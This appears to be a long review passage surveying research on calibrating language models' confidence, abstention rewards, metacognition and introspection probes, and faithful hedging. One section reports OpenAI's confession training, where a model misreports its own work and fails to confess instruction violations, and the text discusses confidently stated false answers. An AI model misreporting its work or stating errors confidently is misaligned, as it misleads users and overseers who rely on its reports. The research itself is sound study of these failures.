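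Removing the division restores the signal, but a threshold of 90% carries a penalty of 9, so a few prompts can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the best decision unchanged. They raise b gradually from 0 to 1, so that the differences between thresholds are large early on and training is stable later. With b fixed at 1 from the start, the model didn't learn to distinguish the thresholds.

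He and colleagues compared this method with RLCR, using a program to withhold answers when RLCR's confidence was too low. On a 30-billion-parameter model, their method's accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for RLCR. But at any given share of questions answered, the two methods had similar error rates, so He and colleagues' model was not clearly better at spotting its errors. Its advantage was that it could become more cautious, whereas RLCR's model stated only round values such as 0.8 and 0.9, which left few possible cut-offs.

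Neither method could make up for missing knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, where the 30-billion-parameter model could answer only 8% of the questions correctly, both methods missed the target by about 37 points on average.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a different failure, using a reward of 1 point for a right answer, *a* points for abstaining and 0 for an error. Under this reward, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above *a*. With *a* set to 0.4, a model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up abstaining on every training problem. Most attempts fail early in training, so abstaining earns more and becomes more common. Once the model almost always abstains, it produces too few right answers to learn from, and the updates that could make it answer again shrink towards zero.

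Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − a) ln P(right) + a ln(1 − P(wrong))

The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers disappear, so the model still has an incentive to solve problems. The formula also changes how often the model should try. If it would be right with probability p when it tries, the quantity is highest when it always tries for p above a, and otherwise tries a share (1 − a) ÷ (1 − p) of the time. With a at 0.8 and p at 0.4, the model should try one time in three, whereas under the original points it should never try. GracefulRL thus avoids the collapse by allowing some guesses that the threshold rule would forbid.

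Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five values of a, each matched to a sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to be careful and avoid guessing. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems. Right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points, but the model could solve few of the problems, so it lost about 15% of its right answers, or slightly more. At that setting, at most two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, below the 80% threshold.

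Across the maths tests, GracefulRL gave more right answers with fewer errors than RLCR with a cut-off. But He and colleagues found the two approaches about equal, so it isn't clear that training the decision directly gives better discrimination. The direct approach does have an advantage when there is no single answer to attach a confidence to. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, GracefulRL with *a* set to 0.5 reduced losses from 17% to 6% of games and raised wins from 67% to 77%.

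### Changing what the confidence reward compares

Two methods from late 2026 keep RLCR's reward and add to it. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, r, as well as in its answer, c. The model loses points in proportion to (c − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong. This is meant to make the model less confident in an answer when it doubts the reasoning behind it.

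RL-ARC improved on RLCR for two Qwen models trained on maths, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. On other subjects, RL-ARC reduced the ECE from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16 for the smaller model and from 0.22 to 0.17 for the larger, with slightly higher accuracy for both. The AUROC was the same for the smaller model and rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for the larger.

Some of the improvement in calibration may come from a bias in the reward. If both new penalties have weight λ, the best confidence in the answer works out as

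c = p ÷ [1 + λp(1 − p)]

For an uncertain answer, the best confidence to state is always below p, the model's chance of being right. With λ at 0.5, a model with a 60% chance of being right should state about 54%. This bias helps when models are overconfident, as they usually are on unfamiliar subjects, but it would hurt a model that was already calibrated. It can't easily explain the better AUROC, because it lowers confidence without changing how the answers rank by confidence.

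*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) considers a user who accepts only a certain share of errors and so needs a confidence cut-off. For this user, the order of the confidences matters more than their exact values. The paper's method, CARE, pools 384 answers to 12 questions, sorts them by confidence, and finds the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping errors below a limit such as 5%. Right answers get a larger reward the further they lie above the cut-off, and wrong answers the further they lie below it. Additional rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values.

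The share of maths questions that a system could answer with at most 5% errors rose from 0.8% with RLCR to 42.4% with CARE. When the researchers trained on HotpotQA and tested on other subjects, the share rose from 12.3% to 23.6%. RLCR's figures are low partly because it states confidence in round numbers. If 6% of the answers with the highest stated confidence are wrong, no cut-off can meet a 5% limit, and the share drops to zero. CARE's finer numbers help only if they put the answers in the right order. The share on maths was 16.3% when the researchers kept the rewards for varied numbers but removed the cross-question reward.

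Rewards like RLCR's are highest on average when confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is right, as the derivation of RLCR shows. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that such rewards push confidence towards 0 or 1, but this is true only of each single outcome, not of the average over many answers. Their own cross-question reward does push confidence to the extremes on average. With the cut-off held fixed, its average is 2p − 1 multiplied by a quantity that rises with the confidence c, so for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is highest at 100% confidence. Their rewards for varied numbers presumably prevent confidence from collapsing to the extremes.

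The case for CARE therefore depends on its experimental results, which are strong for Qwen2.5-7B but uneven for the smaller Gemma 4 E2B. After training on maths, Gemma could answer only 0.7% of maths questions within the 5% limit, but 38% within a 10% limit. When Gemma was trained on HotpotQA and tested on other subjects, CARE did worse than RLCR at the 5% limit and better at 10%.

### Confidence in single sentences

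A long text may contain both true and false claims, so one confidence score for the whole text is of limited use. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, to describe chest X-rays and add a confidence from 0 to 10 to each sentence. Another model judged whether a radiologist's report on the same X-ray supported each sentence. The researchers applied a logarithmic reward only to the confidence numbers, so training did not reward the model for changing what it reported.

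Training reduced the sentence-level ECE from 0.44 to 0.24 and raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63. The radiologists' reports supported 42% of all the sentences. A third of the sentences had a confidence of at least 8, and the reports supported 56% of these. Only 53 of more than 6,000 sentences had a confidence of 10, and about a third of those lacked support. Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend directing radiologists' attention to low-confidence sentences instead of deleting them, because deletion also removes correct findings.

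A separate version of the model, which gave one confidence for each whole report, had better results. Its ECE fell from 0.64 to 0.11, slightly below the 0.12 of a trained probe. The researchers also asked three raters to judge 50 reports. The correlation between the model's confidence and their ratings rose from 0.07 before training to 0.27, a real but weak relationship in a small sample.

Judging every sentence is expensive, but Wu and colleagues found a way to train with only the final answer to a maths problem. Their model states a confidence for each step of its solution, and the reward depends on a combination of these numbers. Multiplying them reflects the need for every step to be right, but it lets the model spread its doubt across all the steps. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, which may be accurate for the whole solution although no step looks doubtful. If the reward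 uses the lowest number instead, the model has to single out a weak step to express doubt. With GPT-5 judging each step, this method gave an AUROC of 0.79 for single steps, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training.

### Dependence on the grader

Every one of these rewards needs something to decide whether an answer is right, and the model learns to predict that decision. If the grader rejects a share α of right answers and accepts a share β of wrong ones, the best confidence to state is

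p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, an answer that is 95% likely to be right has an 86% chance of being marked correct. To match the grading, the model should state 86%. Tan and colleagues list grading errors among the limitations of their work. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, they counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected text exactly, so the model was learning to estimate the chance of a match. In the X-ray study, a true finding counted as unsupported if the radiologist hadn't mentioned it.

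Confidence is also harder to interpret when an answer can be partly right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues scored whole X-ray reports for quality from 0 to 1 instead of marking them right or wrong. The same reward then favours stating the report's expected score, so a confidence of 60% could mean that the report is certain to be mediocre or that it may be excellent or poor. Tan and colleagues' conditions cover only answers that are wholly right or wholly wrong.

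The models in these experiments are also small. Most have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 30 billion. In He and colleagues' comparison, RLCR fell short of the accuracy target by an average of 9 percentage points at 4 billion parameters and 2.5 points at 30 billion. This is encouraging for larger models, but it is a single comparison within one model family.

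## What does a model learn when it is trained to predict its own accuracy?

Training with rewards like RLCR's makes confidence accurate on familiar tasks and much less accurate on others, possibly because a model can produce good confidence scores in two ways. It may use something about its own state as it processes the question, such as whether one answer stands out from the rest. Or it may have learned from its training questions that it does well on geography and badly on birthdays, and score its confidence by topic. Both methods can produce calibrated scores on familiar topics, but only the first gives the model a basis for its score when the topic is new.

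### Ten models and their own test results

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated which of these a model learns. (Metacognition means assessing one's own knowledge and acting on the assessment.) They used ten open models, which they describe as having 3 to 9 billion parameters, although one, Microsoft's phi-4, has 14 billion. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions in subjects from law to physics), MedMCQA (about 120,000 medical questions) and 120,000 computer-generated arithmetic problems, such as 48,213 × 87. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five datasets.

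The researchers kept whole topics out of training to test confidence on unfamiliar material. These were history, philosophy and computer science from MMLU-Pro, three medical subjects from MedMCQA, and multiplication by a single digit from the arithmetic set.

They measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then attached a probe to the end of the network and trained it, along with a small set of extra weights, to predict this accuracy from the question and its options before the model answered. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on the held-out topics was 0.73, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.04 when they asked the models, before this training, for their chance of being right.

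The probe did better than the stated percentages for every model and dataset, but the two methods differed in both training and how confidence was read. The prompts also lacked the chat format that many of these models normally use, which may have made the stated percentages worse than usual.

### The same wrong answer every time

Yax and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with the models' accuracy and also with their output consistency, which they calculated as

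consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln M

Here M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, −Σ p ln p. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. It does not depend on which option is correct, as these examples with four options show.

| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
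|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the model reliably picks the same wrong option. It is as consistent as in the first row, so a probe that relied only on consistency would give both questions the same confidence. Suppose a model puts 97% on one option in each of 100 questions, and that option is correct in 80 of them. The average accuracy is 78%, so the probe would minimize its squared error by predicting 78% every time. Those predictions would be well calibrated, but they wouldn't distinguish the 20 questions where the model favors a wrong option from the other 80.

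The probe for Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly on the held-out medical topics. Its confidence was high on questions the model got right and lower on those it answered inconsistently, but it was also high on many questions where accuracy was close to zero. Its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The probe never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was often lower. This would also be expected if the probe relied on consistency, which is lowest when every option has a probability of 25%.

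The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the same model's probe had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The table shows averages across the ten models. A positive difference means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | +0.23 |
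| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. Multiplying by one digit closely resembles the other arithmetic problems, while philosophy has little in common with chemistry. To check this, they measured how far each of the 38,581 test questions was in meaning from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

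The probes also learned to follow consistency first. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, they later learned to predict accuracy almost perfectly for the questions they were trained on, but this never generalized to the held-out topics.

### First-person and third-person metacognition

Yax and colleagues describe tracking consistency as a form of first-person metacognition, in which the model detects how concentrated its own beliefs are. It can do this for any question. They compare tracking accuracy to third-person metacognition, in which the model learns from its record how well it does on certain kinds of question, as an outside observer could. That record is little help in predicting how well it will do on other kinds.

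One explanation is that consistency carries over to new topics because a model has no direct access to the truth and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. A 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian found a similar result in people, whose confidence in visual judgments followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

They also argue informally that no finite system could fully describe the limits of its own knowledge, because the description would take up storage and would also have to cover itself. This argument seems weaker, because a description can be much shorter than what it describes. For example, "I know the capital of every country" covers about two hundred facts.

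The probe sits at the end of the network, just before the model turns its activations into probabilities for the options, and consistency might be easy to read there. The researchers therefore repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The preference for consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA was as strong as before, so information about consistency is available well before the model produces its answer. The correlation with accuracy on held-out topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and the preference for accuracy on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

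A third-person record fits the arithmetic result less well. A model that knew only that it was bad at multiplication would make the same prediction for every multiplication problem, and even a detailed record, sorted by the size of the numbers, would miss many individual failures. A correlation of 0.99 on one type of problem seems too high for such a record to explain. Perhaps the 108,000 training problems taught the adapted network to do arithmetic better than the original model could, which would let it spot the original's mistakes. It would then be checking another model's work, which is neither kind of metacognition.

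Arithmetic is also the only subject where confidence on a held-out topic followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency, so the effect of distance is hard to separate from the effect of arithmetic itself. The study tested only fairly small models, compressed to fit on one chip, on multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning.

Still, the main result is evidence against the idea that calibration training will teach models to recognise errors they make consistently. It supports the conjecture that models cannot separate their true answers from their false ones well enough for this. The result is more encouraging for efforts to match a model's wording to its intrinsic uncertainty, because the signal they need is the one that carries over to new topics.

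### Could another model make the same predictions?

Calling consistency tracking "first-person" implies that the model has information about itself that an observer lacks. Yax and colleagues did not test whether another model could predict the model's consistency just as well, which might be possible if models tend to waver on the same questions.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this kind of test on simpler behaviour. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its reply to a prompt would be, then ran the prompt to check. They trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on 30,000 examples each of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of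 the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6%.

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on another model's replies to change its behaviour. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour. Memorisation of its past replies would not explain this. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates the start of its reply and derives the property from that.

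The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" (76.5% to 74.5%). The models also failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story. Simulating an answer can show what the model would say, but not whether it is true. Binder and colleagues make a similar point about predicting correctness, which depends on facts the model cannot access directly.

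Models without special training show no sign of this access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured how much more likely each model was to write one sentence than the other, and also asked it directly about the sentences' grammar. The two measures correlated at 0.25 at most. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result.

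This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' results, since their models also predicted themselves poorly before training. But Song and colleagues point out that the earlier study did not control for how much its models differed. Two very different models may predict each other badly even if neither has special access to itself.

Comparing a model's judgments about itself with its judgments about another model can also be too demanding a test. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models whether their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words, was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after writing a sentence they had been told to make crazy and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's. However,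 software normally applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the model has no internal record of it and can only infer it from the sampled text.

A model's access to itself seems to help it only a little in predicting whether its answers are correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers better than Llama did, and attributes this to Qwen's greater knowledge. When the models saw only the questions, neither had an advantage in predicting its own correctness.

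Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Masked by Consensus* that such results obscured a real advantage. They compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Someone who knew which factual questions one model got right could therefore predict another's results with about 80% accuracy, without examining the second model.

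Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the model's own activations did better on factual questions in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but no better on maths.

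This selection puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model knows the answer now misleads it. But such signs would exist only if models carried some information about their own success, and the selection produced no advantage in maths. Models therefore seem to have real, if limited, access to information about themselves. The advantage grew through the layers of the network, which is consistent with a model retrieving a fact from memory. The result also suggests that much of what a probe learns about a model's chance of success is how hard the question is, which other models can detect too.

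### Games in which self-knowledge pays

A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested whether models use such information with two games inspired by research in which animals can reveal uncertainty by declining a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. It has seen how well the teammate did on earlier questions, and its goal is to maximise the number the team gets right. A model that can judge its own confidence should pass the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman compared each decision with whether the model had answered the same question correctly before. Because a model could instead decide by how hard a question looks, he controlled for the question's topic, its length and, where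 possible, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models made some use of their own confidence, and newer ones generally did better, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest correlation between earlier success and the decision to answer was 0.3. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how closely decisions followed the model's uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty was accurate. The highest correlation on this measure was nearly 0.5.

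Visible signs of difficulty often predicted the models' decisions as well or better, and some of those signs were misleading. For example, several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. The models often seemed to judge how hard a question would be for people rather than for themselves.

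The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have said. The model is told that its earlier answer, which it cannot see, was wrong, and it must give a different one. Because rewording a prompt can itself change the answer, Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt in which the model was told that its earlier answer had been lost.

After allowing for that, the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) did well enough on both sets of multiple-choice questions to rule out the simpler strategies Ackerman considered, such as choosing at random or picking an implausible option. The models that did well here did not always do well at delegating, so predicting an answer and judging confidence in it may be separate skills. All the models are from 2024 and 2025,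 and current ones may do better at both.

### Planting a concept in the activations

Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on its internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that represented dust. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

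With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Adding the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more "yes" answers, which rules out the possibility that the injections made the model more likely to say "yes" in general.

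The model still missed most injections. In one trial, it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm, which was the concept Lindsey had injected. Models that had only been pretrained did no better than chance. So post-training, which often harms calibration, seems necessary for this kind of self-report.

Later work found similar effects in open models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted a concept in Qwen-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation. The model's later token probabilities still carried up to 1.66 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify perfectly which of nine concepts they had used. The paper also cites an experiment in which removing activation patterns linked to refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Training that makes a model less likely to discuss its inner workings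 may therefore hide some of this ability.

It is less clear what the models detect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can tell that something unusual has happened without being able to identify the concept. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection, so they may have been detecting only that something was odd.

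Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. When Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while those models read a sentence, they could name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly, so they did not simply confuse injected concepts with text. But this doesn't show that they could pass the harder test.

Singh and colleagues found a related problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. In one, they gave a model a fact it knew and a false claim that contradicted it, then asked the model to predict which belief was stronger internally. A simple classifier that saw only two names from the question, such as France and Rome, did at least as well, scoring 50% against Llama 3 70B's 46% and 57% against Gemma 3 27B's 48%. The models could have succeeded by using patterns in the questions, as an outside observer would.

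In another check, the researchers defined the labels by an arbitrary pattern of activations unrelated to the meaning of the text, and the models' success fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. This is weaker evidence against models having access to their own states, because a model could have access to meaningful states, such as doubt, without being able to report arbitrary ones.

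Singh and colleagues argue that strong introspection requires a model to represent facts about its own representations, and that none of these experiments shows that models do this. A simpler mechanism would be enough for reliable confidence if it predicted errors. But detecting anomalies may not help much with errors that a model makes consistently, because these may not be detectable as anomalies.

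### Training models to confess

The same limit could affect attempts to train models to admit their faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow an answer with a confession, in which the model lists what the answer should have done and states whether it did. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences with these numbers but did not get the lengths right, then admitted this in its confession.

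In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations it failed to confess was higher, because some responses had nothing to confess. If the model had broken an instruction in a fifth of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

Yona and colleagues cite this work, by Joglekar and colleagues, as showing that confession does not carry over to hallucinations. In its own, more favourable account, OpenAI lists hallucinations among the behaviours tested and says that the model was very likely to confess to such behaviours. Both accounts could be right if the model confessed to hallucinations less often than to other faults, which an overall average would not show. But the experiment supports Yona and colleagues' conjecture less clearly than their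 summary suggests.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. Factual errors may be especially hard to detect, because rereading a false date does not show that it is false, whereas a model can check a letter's length by recounting the words. One could test this by asking for confessions after factual questions and grouping the errors by how consistently the model repeats them. If Yax and colleagues are right, the model should admit many of the errors on which its answers vary and few of those it always repeats, except on questions close to its training data.

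## Can a model's wording be made to match its internal uncertainty?

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal its uncertainty. It may give three different birthdays for the same person, yet sound equally sure each time. Yona and colleagues want the doubt a model expresses in words to match its intrinsic uncertainty, which is its tendency to give conflicting answers to the same question. They call this goal faithful uncertainty. A model that met it would say "I'm confident" when it would probably repeat its answer and "I'm not sure" when it might well contradict it.

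With this proposal, Yona and colleagues narrow the definition of hallucination to confident errors, which are false statements made without appropriate qualification. If a model gives a wrong date but marks it as a guess, they treat the date as a hypothesis for the reader to check.

Yona and colleagues argue that hedging avoids the loss of correct answers that comes with abstaining. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 60% confidence, and 60 of them are right. To avoid the 40 errors by abstaining, it would have to withhold all 100 answers, because it is equally confident in each. If it can hedge, it can give all 100 and mark each as doubtful. They compare such a model to a doctor whom patients trust because she tells them which diagnoses are firm and which are hypotheses.

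Hedging lets the reader decide whether to rely on an answer, but it does not help the model tell the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. The reader often knows better than the model how serious a mistake would be, and may be able to look the answer up. Readers who can't check the answer benefit much less from the hedge.

In principle, faithful wording is easier to achieve than accurate confidence, because developers can measure whether wording matches the model's own behaviour by asking the same question several times. Accurate confidence has to match facts in the world, which the model may have no way to verify. The evidence that confidence training teaches models to track output consistency more readily than accuracy on new topics supports this claim.

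### Comparing words with repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, worked out how to measure the match. For each claim in a reply, they estimate two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the model's intrinsic confidence: they sample 20 more answers to the question and take the share that do not contradict the claim. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" are compatible answers to where Barack Obama was born, so they count as agreement. The other is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. A second language model estimates the decisiveness and judges which answers conflict. Then

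faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

If a reply contains several claims, their gaps are averaged. The table shows the formula applied to two dates of birth, each worded in two ways, with ten new samples for each date.

| Samples that agree with the date | Is the date right? | Wording | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | Perhaps | Stated flatly, read as 100% | 0.6 |
| 6 of 10 | Perhaps | "Probably", read as 60% | 1.0 |
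| 10 of 10 | No | Stated flatly, read as 100% | 1.0 |
| 10 of 10 | No | "Possibly", read as 50% | 0.5 |

For the first date, the model scores best by hedging. If the date is wrong, the hedge also keeps it from counting as a hallucination under the new definition. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

The second date is wrong, but the model gives it every time, so stating it flatly earns a perfect score. Hedging would have warned the reader but halved the score.

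### Errors that a model always repeats

Yona and colleagues still count the second date as a hallucination, writing that "a confident error remains an hallucination (albeit a faithful one)". Their definition therefore includes both errors that a model could flag using its own uncertainty and errors that it could not. Their remedy, faithful wording, does nothing for the second kind.

They reply that the second group are "honest mistakes", which developers can reduce only by giving models more knowledge, and they present faithful uncertainty as a complement to that work. In 2024, Yona and colleagues also gave two reasons why a model should not hedge such answers. If the model had absorbed a falsehood from conspiracy forums and firmly held it, a hedge would misrepresent the model's state. And if the model can't tell which of its firm answers are false, it could match its wording to its accuracy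 only by hedging them all equally.

Hedging every answer equally can still be useful, even though it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose a model is asked 100 medical questions, gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, and gets 80 right. If its wording matched its internal uncertainty, all 100 answers would sound certain, and the 20 wrong ones would mislead the reader. If every answer were instead marked "about 80%" likely to be right, the reader would know to check before acting on any of them. A developer who has graded answers can provide that warning, which faithful wording alone would leave out.

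The more often models repeat their errors, the more of the problem remains. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, comparing two answers missed most of Claude Opus 4.5's errors. Comparing more answers would catch more of them, but a version of the model whose wording matched its internal uncertainty would probably still have stated many of its errors with full or nearly full confidence.

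The new definition also makes it possible to report fewer hallucinations without making fewer false statements. Developers who adopt it should publish both counts.

### What models do when asked to hedge

To compare models, Yona, Aharoni and Geva sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average those ten values. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). This method prevents a model from scoring well just because its questions are easy and its answers are nearly always consistent. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

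Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence, but such wording can score higher. If a model called every answer fifty-fifty, its wording would be 0.45 away from the middle of the lowest confidence bin, 0.35 from the next, and so on. The average distance would be 0.25, giving a cMFG of 0.75. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 therefore isn't enough to show that a model hedges more when it is less confident.

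With an ordinary prompt, the five GPT and Gemini models in the 2024 study never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge uncertain answers, the highest score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on PopQA. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) made a more thorough attempt to match models' wording to their uncertainty through prompts. In tests of 16 models on ten datasets, simple requests to express uncertainty helped somewhat, whatever the exact wording. None of twelve more elaborate techniques, such as giving worked examples or a persona, raised a model's average score by more than 0.08. The paper's own method uses a language model to write a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that describes the model receiving it as highly aware of its own uncertainty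 and gives examples of hedges.

On PopQA, these prompts raised GPT-4o mini's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Both models still reached about 0.69 when the researchers removed the description of self-awareness and kept the advice on hedging, so most of the gain came from that advice. None of the four models in this comparison scored above 0.75, so more frequent hedging could account for much of the improvement.

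MetaFaith also tests whether methods that match confidence to accuracy make wording more faithful. Two of the three methods cut cMFG below 0.3. The third, temperature scaling, adjusts all of a model's token probabilities by one factor. It raised cMFG in eight of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate confidence and faithful wording are separate goals, although the mixed result for temperature scaling suggests that they needn't conflict.

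### Fine-tuning on a model's own doubts

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues trained a model on its own answers after adding hedges to them. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions, compared each answer with the other nine, and chose a hedge based on how many agreed. On their fixed scale, "possible" stands for agreement of 40% to 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70%, and "certain" for more than 90%. Another model then worked the hedge into the answer.

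Because all ten answers go into the training data, the model should learn to attach hedges without changing how often it gives each answer. Eikema and colleagues sampled from the model again after training and found that the distribution of answers had barely changed.

The cMFG of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, compared with 0.58 when the researchers only asked it to hedge. Its cMFG reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Uniform doubt does not explain the 0.78, because the model used the whole scale of hedges, although a model that always said "fifty-fifty" would score almost as high.

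More than half of the model's PopQA answers were hedged with "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". Someone who asked who directed the film would read this as a denial, although the hedge was meant to mark a very doubtful guess. The researchers counted any answer that contained the correct name as right, so this wording did not lower the accuracy figures. When a model's confidence in a name is this low, "I don't know" would be a better answer.

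### Steering expressed doubt from inside

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, changed a model's activations instead of retraining it. They collected the questions that the model answered with the most expressed doubt and those it answered with the least, averaged its activations for each group, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations made the model sound less sure, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A difference computed from one set of questions also worked on two others.

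To make the wording more faithful, they added the pattern when a classifier predicted that an answer would be false. They measured the model's intrinsic uncertainty from the spread of meanings in its sampled answers, and set the pattern's strength according to how far that uncertainty exceeded the doubt the model expressed. Confident errors fell by about 30% on average across four models. A random pattern of the same strength also helped, but much less. On one dataset, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors from 40% of questions to 35%, while the real pattern cut them to 26%.

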